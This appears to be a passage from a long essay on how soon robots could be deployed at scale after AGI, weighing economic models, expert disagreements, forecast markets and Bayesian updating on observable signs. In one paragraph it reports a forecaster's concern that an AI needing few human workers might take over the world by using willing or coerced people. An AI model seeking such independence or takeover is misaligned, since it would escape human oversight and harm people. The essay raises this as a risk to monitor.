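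Epoch AI acknowledges that the missing distinction between manual and cognitive tasks is likely to matter, since AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. It left the distinction out because including it would make the calculations harder, and because nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or what robots would need in order to do them. It also warns that data about physical tasks may be especially expensive, which the model doesn't account for. The date at which *GATE* reaches full automation is therefore not a forecast for robots. The model is also biased toward later dates in one respect, because it leaves out any effect of AI on research in other fields, which might include robotics.

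In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) explicitly assumes that AGI can do all human work given enough computing power, including physical work done by controlling machines. Where necessary, he counts energy as part of computing power. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as literature and perhaps academic economics, which doesn't. He proves that computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, after which output grows as fast as computing power. People can still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to have computers do the same work.

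These results describe where the economy ends up, but not when. In the model, each type of work has its own date by which AI can do it. AI could become able to do plumbing a month or a century after accountancy, and the economy would still end up in the same place.

### An 81-year gap

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts a number on that wait. Bara, who teaches at a business school in Barcelona, assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work. In his numerical example, computing power grows about 22% a year, and machines can take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap is

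ln(10,000,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 81 years.

This figure depends on only two assumptions, the growth rate of computing power and the ratio of ten million. If computing power tripled every year, as Amodei says the AI industry's does, the gap would be about 15 years. The research Bara cites would also allow a ratio as low as a hundred, which would cut the gap to about four years at the same growth rate.

Bara also appears to have made a mistake with units. He cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can perform about 10²² operations a second, then uses 10²² as the total for a whole year, which is about 30 million times too low. Correcting this alone brings physical automation forward from 92 years to about six, and makes mental work automatable already. His example also covers only a billion hours of work a year, the output of half a million people. He calls the numbers rough, and his main point is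 about workers' share of income rather than dates. But his model assumes that machines need only computing power, so it leaves out any delay caused by robot hands, factories or repairs.

### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder also uses input-output tables, this time the US government's 2017 figures for 402 industries, to work out how fast an economy could grow once machines do all its work. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which every part of such an economy could grow together, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

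The doubling time stays short even under some fairly pessimistic assumptions. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would hardly affect growth. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, the doubling time would be 20 months. An economy that burned no fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

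Binder again assumes present production methods, which makes his estimate cautious because firms designed those methods for human workers. He measures physical output instead of GDP because prices would change too much for GDP to be meaningful. The yearly doubling describes an economy that already consists mostly of machine-making industries, not the first years after AGI. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time.

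The least certain assumption is that AGI could do the physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He also thinks that hardware isn't the bottleneck, since industrial arms have been more precise than human ones for over half a century. But Lee and Brooks say robots lack more than precision, and an animator doesn't need to feel a bolt starting to cross its thread. If Binder is wrong and AGI can't do the physical work, the yearly doubling can't start until somebody solves that problem.

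Binder's assumptions about bottlenecks are stricter than those of Jones and Tonetti. He fixes the recipe for each product, so a factory with twice as much of everything except electricity can't make anything extra. In the formula, this means an *r* of minus infinity, where output depends only on whichever input is scarcer. Growth is still fast because the economy can make more of whatever it lacks, including robots. The main disagreement is therefore about whether physical input has to stay scarce, and the value of *r* matters much less.

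This also helps with tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move over from the other 19. This works only if those people can learn the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's thought experiment, which assumes that the people doing the remaining tasks get no extra help, finds that perfectly automating 95% of the economy would raise output only about 3.6-fold.

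### Whether scarcity would delay robots or attract them

A bottleneck could slow investment in robots by limiting how much richer cheap thinking makes everybody, but even the small gain some economists expect would be enough to pay for mass deployment. An 18% gain in an economy the size of America's would be worth more than $5 trillion a year, over four times the cost of making a million robots a month at $100,000 each. The gain would arrive gradually, though, and people would want to spend most of it on other things.

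Scarcity would also make robots more profitable. In Jones and Tonetti's thought experiment, the share of income that goes to tasks AI can't do rises from two thirds to nearly all, and total income grows too, so pay for physical work rises by about 78%. As an invented example, suppose a $100,000 robot can replace a worker who earns $40,000 a year, but costs $25,000 a year to run and repair. It saves $15,000 a year and takes almost seven years to pay for itself. If the worker's pay rose by 78%, to about $71,000, the robot would save $46,000 a year and pay for itself in just over two years. Companies would have a reason to buy the unreliable early robots that Lee worries about.

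However, nobody changes jobs in that thought experiment. In Kording and Marinescu's model, desk workers who lose their jobs move into physical ones, which can reverse the result. The table extends the thought experiment, keeping σ at 0.3. Desk workers, manual workers and machines each start with a third of all income, and there is no time to build more machines. The first row is the original case, which comes to 19% when calculated precisely.

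| Share of desk workers who move into manual jobs | Rise in output | Change in manual pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | +78% |
| A fifth | 29% | +28% |
| Half | 39% | −22% |
| All | 48% | −63% |

If more than about a third of them moved, manual workers would earn less than they did before AGI. Each worker would have fewer tools, vehicles and buildings to work with, and these, rather than labor, would become the scarce input. Investors would then earn more by building ordinary equipment than by buying robots to replace cheap workers. Manual pay would recover as the equipment arrived, but by then robot makers might have lost several years of sales.

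It is hard to say how many people would move into physical work. Accountants can't become electricians in a month, and many wouldn't want to. But AI could coach them through factory work, as in *AI 2027*. The better this coaching works, the faster companies could build robot factories, but the less they would need the robots.

Cheap labour would mainly delay mediocre robots. Todd's estimates put a mass-produced robot at less than a dollar an hour, plus the cost of the AI that controls it. Even if the wage for a $20-an-hour job fell to about $7, such a robot would still be much cheaper than a person. The models therefore give some reason to expect a shorter wait between *R*, the first robot worth copying, and mass deployment, provided the robot is reliable enough to keep its costs low.

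These models are less useful for estimating the wait between AGI and *R*. High pay for physical work can make a slow or fragile robot worth buying, but a robot that can't do the job earns nothing, however much the job pays. A shortage of physical labor would still increase spending on research, and robots that companies bought early would collect the data that Goldberg thinks the industry lacks. None of these models estimates how many years that would save.

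## Observations by 2030 that would favour one view

Nobody can observe the lag between AGI and large-scale robot deployment until AGI arrives. If AGI arrived in 2029, only a year or so of the lag would have passed by the end of 2030. Evidence from before AGI bears only on parts of the lag: how far robots are from being worth mass-producing, how fast factories could build them, and whether customers want them.

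Cotra, Binder and Kokotajlo all expect very capable AI to supply much of what robots lack, so clumsy robots in 2030 would be little evidence against their views if AGI hadn't arrived by then. Capable robots before AGI would be much stronger evidence against a ten-year lag, because a robot worth mass-producing would already exist. Disappointing results count most when they concern something that better software can't fix, such as a motor that wears out.

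Clara Collier, who chaired the debate between Cotra and Lee, asked what they would expect to see in the next two or three years if Cotra's ten-year forecast was on track. They mostly agreed on what to measure. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make. Lee wants to follow the number of humanoids, their abilities, their cost and how easily people can repair them. Neither gave a figure that would change their mind.

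### Chores in strangers' homes

Rivière and Denain think transfer is the main bottleneck for today's robots, so if the lag will be short, robots should get better each year at handling unfamiliar rooms and objects. If Brooks and Goldberg are right, the robots that work reliably in 2030 will still do narrow jobs in places arranged for them.

A fair test would keep the robot's maker from choosing the homes or seeing the list of chores. The testers would count the chores the robot finished without help and time each one. They could also repeat Rivière and Denain's assessment of 14 tasks. Cotra mentions Google DeepMind's 2025 videos of robots handling small disturbances around them. She expects this technology to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and says total stagnation would lengthen her forecast for the robot path.

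In 2018 Brooks put dates on a similar ability, getting around almost any US home despite steps and clutter. He predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet given the demonstration, which put the product dates "in real danger". Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes, says the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people around. But a product that went on sale in 2030 would satisfy his "no earlier than" date and still be a strong sign of a short lag, so whether a cautious prediction holds is a poor guide to who was right about the lag.

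Evidence of this kind has already shortened one expert's estimate. After Physical Intelligence's robots did most of the tasks in his robot Olympics, Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He hadn't expected a robot to do anything useful in a human space so soon, even as a demonstration.

Unseen human workers are the most likely source of error in these observations. Brooks says that three groups support Waymo's driverless taxis: staff who answer passengers' calls, others who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. He also counts at least three people in every delivery by a food robot: one who loads it, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) uses the rate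 of human intervention as his key measure for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make a profit. Minutes of human help per hour of robot work would be a good measure for other robots too.

### Robots that people steer

The teleoperation test could give a clearer result by 2030. A profitable business in remotely steered robots by then is more likely on Cotra's view than on Lee's, and it would be good evidence for a short lag. The lack of such a business would be weaker evidence for a long lag, because operators' limited touch and control could also explain it.

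The key measure is whether customers renew their contracts at a price that covers the robot, its operator and its repairs, since a robot maker that wants training data may charge much less. The number of robots per operator also matters. An operator who earns $5 an hour and looks after ten robots adds only 50 cents an hour to the cost of each, so a business could become profitable long before its robots worked alone. A count of autonomous robots should exclude these, though. The Manifold market *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* excluded 1X's Neo because people mostly control it remotely.

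### Repairs and hands

The durability Lee worries about can be measured as the hours of ordinary work a robot does between breakdowns. If a repair costs $1,000, as in the earlier invented example, a breakdown every 80 hours adds $12.50 to the cost of an hour's work, while a breakdown every 1,000 hours adds $1. Robots that ran for close to 1,000 hours between breakdowns by 2030 would remove Lee's main reason for expecting a long ramp. If makers had put hundreds of thousands of robots to work and they still broke down about every 80 hours, a long lag would look much more likely.

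However, an average over all robots could be very misleading. When output doubles every year, about half of the robots ever made are less than a year old, so a fleet whose joints failed after two years would look reliable for as long as production kept growing. The figures should instead track all the robots built in a given year until they break.

Battery life is a less useful sign of a long lag, because a factory can give its robots spare batteries. According to R&D World, the consultancy Bain says that humanoids run for about two hours on a charge and that a full eight-hour shift could be up to ten years away.

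Cotra wants to know whether anybody could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, forecasters would have to guess when someone will invent one.

The slow development of robot hands gives some support to the pessimists. Grippers with two parallel fingers date from the mid-1960s, and Brooks says they are still the dominant kind of robot hand. He expects dexterous hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, though he adds "I hope!" to the later date. He also predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036.

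A robot hand's appearance is a poor indicator of what it can do. Goldberg told Nautilus that he saw many impressive new hands at the 2026 robotics conference in China, but that robots still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. However, slow progress on hands would be weaker evidence for a long lag than slow progress on repairs, because robots with simple grippers have already done more than Holson expected.

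### Counting robots in paid work

Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" because he expects specialised machines to improve whatever happens. If robotics advanced quickly and companies still made few humanoids, he would conclude that people would keep an essential role. If humanoids could fill a growing share of jobs without any changes to the workplace, he could imagine them taking over completely after a decade or so. He says a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

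Cotra sees Lee's point about humanoids, but would count any machine that took over more of the physical work that AI depends on. Key (2026) describes driverless forklifts that shelve boxes of beer at a brewery in Adelaide, using a fairly old kind of robotics. Cotra would count machines like these, but Lee would not, and they would not count towards mass deployment.

Shipments of humanoids to factories and warehouses are a better measure than total shipments. If this year's figure of about 9,000 grew by 75% a year, the rate that market analysts' forecasts imply for all humanoids, it would reach about 84,000 in 2030. It would reach about 140,000 if it doubled every year, and about 730,000 if it tripled. Research firms disagree so much about current shipments that the first two outcomes would be hard to tell apart with confidence. Only a much faster rise, or a stall, would be much evidence about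 the lag.

Funding and share prices are even worse guides. In State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, the forecasters admit they had expected investment to trail off while companies struggled to find a product customers needed. Instead, funding roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025 because investors were betting on better AI models. A headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page from August 2026 reports that investors had sent shares in a company famous for its backflipping robot up 460%, yet its chief executive said robots were still years from a "ChatGPT moment". Sales targets can also distort the count of robots. Cone and McLoughlin (2025), in *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, write that Elon Musk's pay deal with Tesla reportedly doesn't pay out in full until the company sells a million humanoids, however useful they are.

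Sales of mediocre robots, such as humanoids for theme parks, still matter because they could pay for the factories that later make useful ones. Reyk Knuhtsen, a guest in ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, compares the humanoid maker Unitree with the drone maker DJI. Before DJI launched its first Phantom around 2013, a competent drone cost around $20,000 and the consumer market hardly existed. People bought drones that couldn't do everything they wanted, the market grew, and DJI now has about 70% of it.

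Employment data will probably provide little evidence for either view by 2030. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger thinks it almost inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Yann Rivière, who co-wrote Epoch AI's robot studies, points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. Even 730,000 robots, each doing half a person's work, would replace only about 5% of those jobs.

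### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra would like somebody to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, from mines to chip factories and power stations, and find out which tasks people still do. She would then track how many people are needed to keep the AI systems running normally, a number she guesses is now in the tens of millions. If her forecast is right, it should fall within a few years as specialised or general robots take over more of the tasks. She cares about the number mainly because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might take over the world with the help of willing or coerced workers.

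Cotra divides the process into three milestones in a post on Planned Obsolescence. At "adequacy", machines can keep a sector going without people, however badly. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming hasn't reached even the first milestone, since tractors would stand idle without farmers. No owner would remove the whole staff to test whether a sector had reached a milestone, and in an earlier post Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential.

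Two practical measures would be the hours of human work per chip or per unit of electricity, and the hours a plant runs with nobody inside. Total employment would be misleading because the industry is growing. If chip output tripled while staff numbers doubled, the work per chip would fall by a third. Lee suspects that chip makers have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, so the work per chip could stay high. That would be stronger evidence for his doubts about self-sufficient AI than for a long lag.

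### Smarter models, same robot data

A short lag is much more likely if general intelligence carries over to controlling a robot. Researchers can test this before AGI by giving each new general model the same robots and tasks as the last one, with no extra robot data. If the best score on kitchen tasks in Anthropic's tests rose from 5.5% to 50% by 2030, that would support Binder's view that an AI able to do all remote work could also operate a robot. A score that stayed low while the same models got much better at desk work would support Goldberg.

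Another measure is how many hours of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a new task. Cotra expects that AI systems that had taken over AI research would learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. If she is right, the hours needed should fall steeply. Goldberg mentions a different route, in which AI agents write the code that controls the robot. If that worked, AI's progress in programming would help robots directly.

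Developers could spoil the comparison by training a general model on robot recordings or on the test tasks. Better tools can also look like a better model, as with the distance-measuring cursor in Anthropic's tests. A model that does well in simulation may still fail with a real robot arm.

### Forecasts with deadlines

Several Metaculus and Manifold questions are due to resolve over the next few years. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot …* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is stricter, counting any mistake that a person has to fix as a failure. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers sales for household work, while *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* counts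 humanoids of any kind. Metaculus' *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots* requires the company to make 1,000 identical robots that work without direct human control.

| Event | Deadline | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla mass-produces humanoids | End of 2027 | 8% | September 2025 |
| General-purpose robot under $20,000 | End of 2029 | 74% | July 2026 |
| Reliable general household robot | End of 2029 | 49% | December 2025 |
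| Household humanoids sold in total | End of 2030 | 3.47 million | October 2025 |
| One million humanoids made | End of 2032 | 76% | December 2025 |

The forecasts for the two robots due by the end of 2029 have moved in opposite directions. The chance of a cheap robot has risen by 29 points from 45% in October 2025, while the chance of a reliable one fell from 67% in January 2025 to 52% in July and 49% in December. Forecasters may expect prices to fall faster than reliability improves, as Lee would, but the reliability figure, from Manifold, is older and may have risen since. The price question is also a weak test of the lag, because many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, which Metaculus lists as one reason for a high probability.

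The household sales forecast looks high beside the professional ones. Shipments would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year from about 55,000 humanoids in 2026 for cumulative shipments to reach 3.47 million by the end of 2030, even if every robot went to a home. Only 23 people had contributed to that forecast. An earlier version with 17 forecasters had a median of 4.7 million, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million.

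Probabilities on small play-money markets can also be inconsistent. In June 2025, the list beside Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* gave a 91% chance of at least 10,000 humanoids but an 88% chance of at least 5,000.

Brooks's predictions about hands and about the danger of standing near walking humanoids run until 1 January 2036. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI could survive without people if a plague killed everyone in the first quarter of that year. Both could be right, since Cotra's forecast includes other routes to self-sufficiency. Cone and McLoughlin report that Goldman Sachs forecasts humanoid sales of $38 billion by 2035. At $20,000 each, that would be 1.9 million robots, far short of mass deployment.

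### Weighing a sign

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives a way to decide how much any of these observations should matter:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of a short lag against a long one before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation if the lag will be short, divided by its chance if the lag will be long.

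As an invented example, take a forecaster who thinks a short lag and a long one equally likely and ignores anything in between. By the end of 2030, independent testers find a robot that does most chores in homes it has never seen, with no retraining and no remote help. She had given this a probability of 0.6 if the lag will be short and 0.15 if it will be long. The odds become

1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.15) = 4,

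or four to one, so she should now be 80% confident in a short lag. Someone who began at 20% would move to 50%.

She should also update if no such robot appears. The probability of that was 0.4 if the lag is short and 0.85 if it is long, which gives odds of about 0.47, or a 32% chance, of a short lag. If she would have ignored the robot's absence, she can't fairly treat its appearance as strong evidence.

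Multiplying the ratios for several signs usually overstates the case, because the signs tend to occur together. If robots also started working in unfamiliar warehouses, that sign might have a ratio of four on its own, and multiplying the two ratios would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But once robots can cope with strangers' homes, they are likely to work in warehouses whether the lag is short or long. If the probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.75, the second ratio is only 1.2, and confidence in a short lag rises from 80% to 83%.

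By this test, the best signs are how well robots work in unfamiliar places, how many hours they run between repairs, and whether general models get better at controlling robots without new robot data. Each concerns something that Cotra and Binder, or Lee, Brooks and Goldberg, consider either the main obstacle or no obstacle at all. Growth in total humanoid shipments, falling prices, rising investment and better videos are likely by 2030 on either view, so their ratios are close to one. A profitable business in remotely operated robots would be a strong sign, but seems unlikely even if the lag turns out to be short.

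An early AGI would change these ratios sharply. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month about 17 months after AGI is announced. If AGI arrived in early 2028 and factories were making only 10,000 robots a month at the end of 2030, that would count much more against Kokotajlo's view than against Lee's.

People would have to agree that AGI had arrived, though, and definitions change. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis, meaning taxis with no human help, wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts taxis that remote operators can assist, because the industry changed what it meant by driverless. He still expects his prediction to hold under the looser definition.
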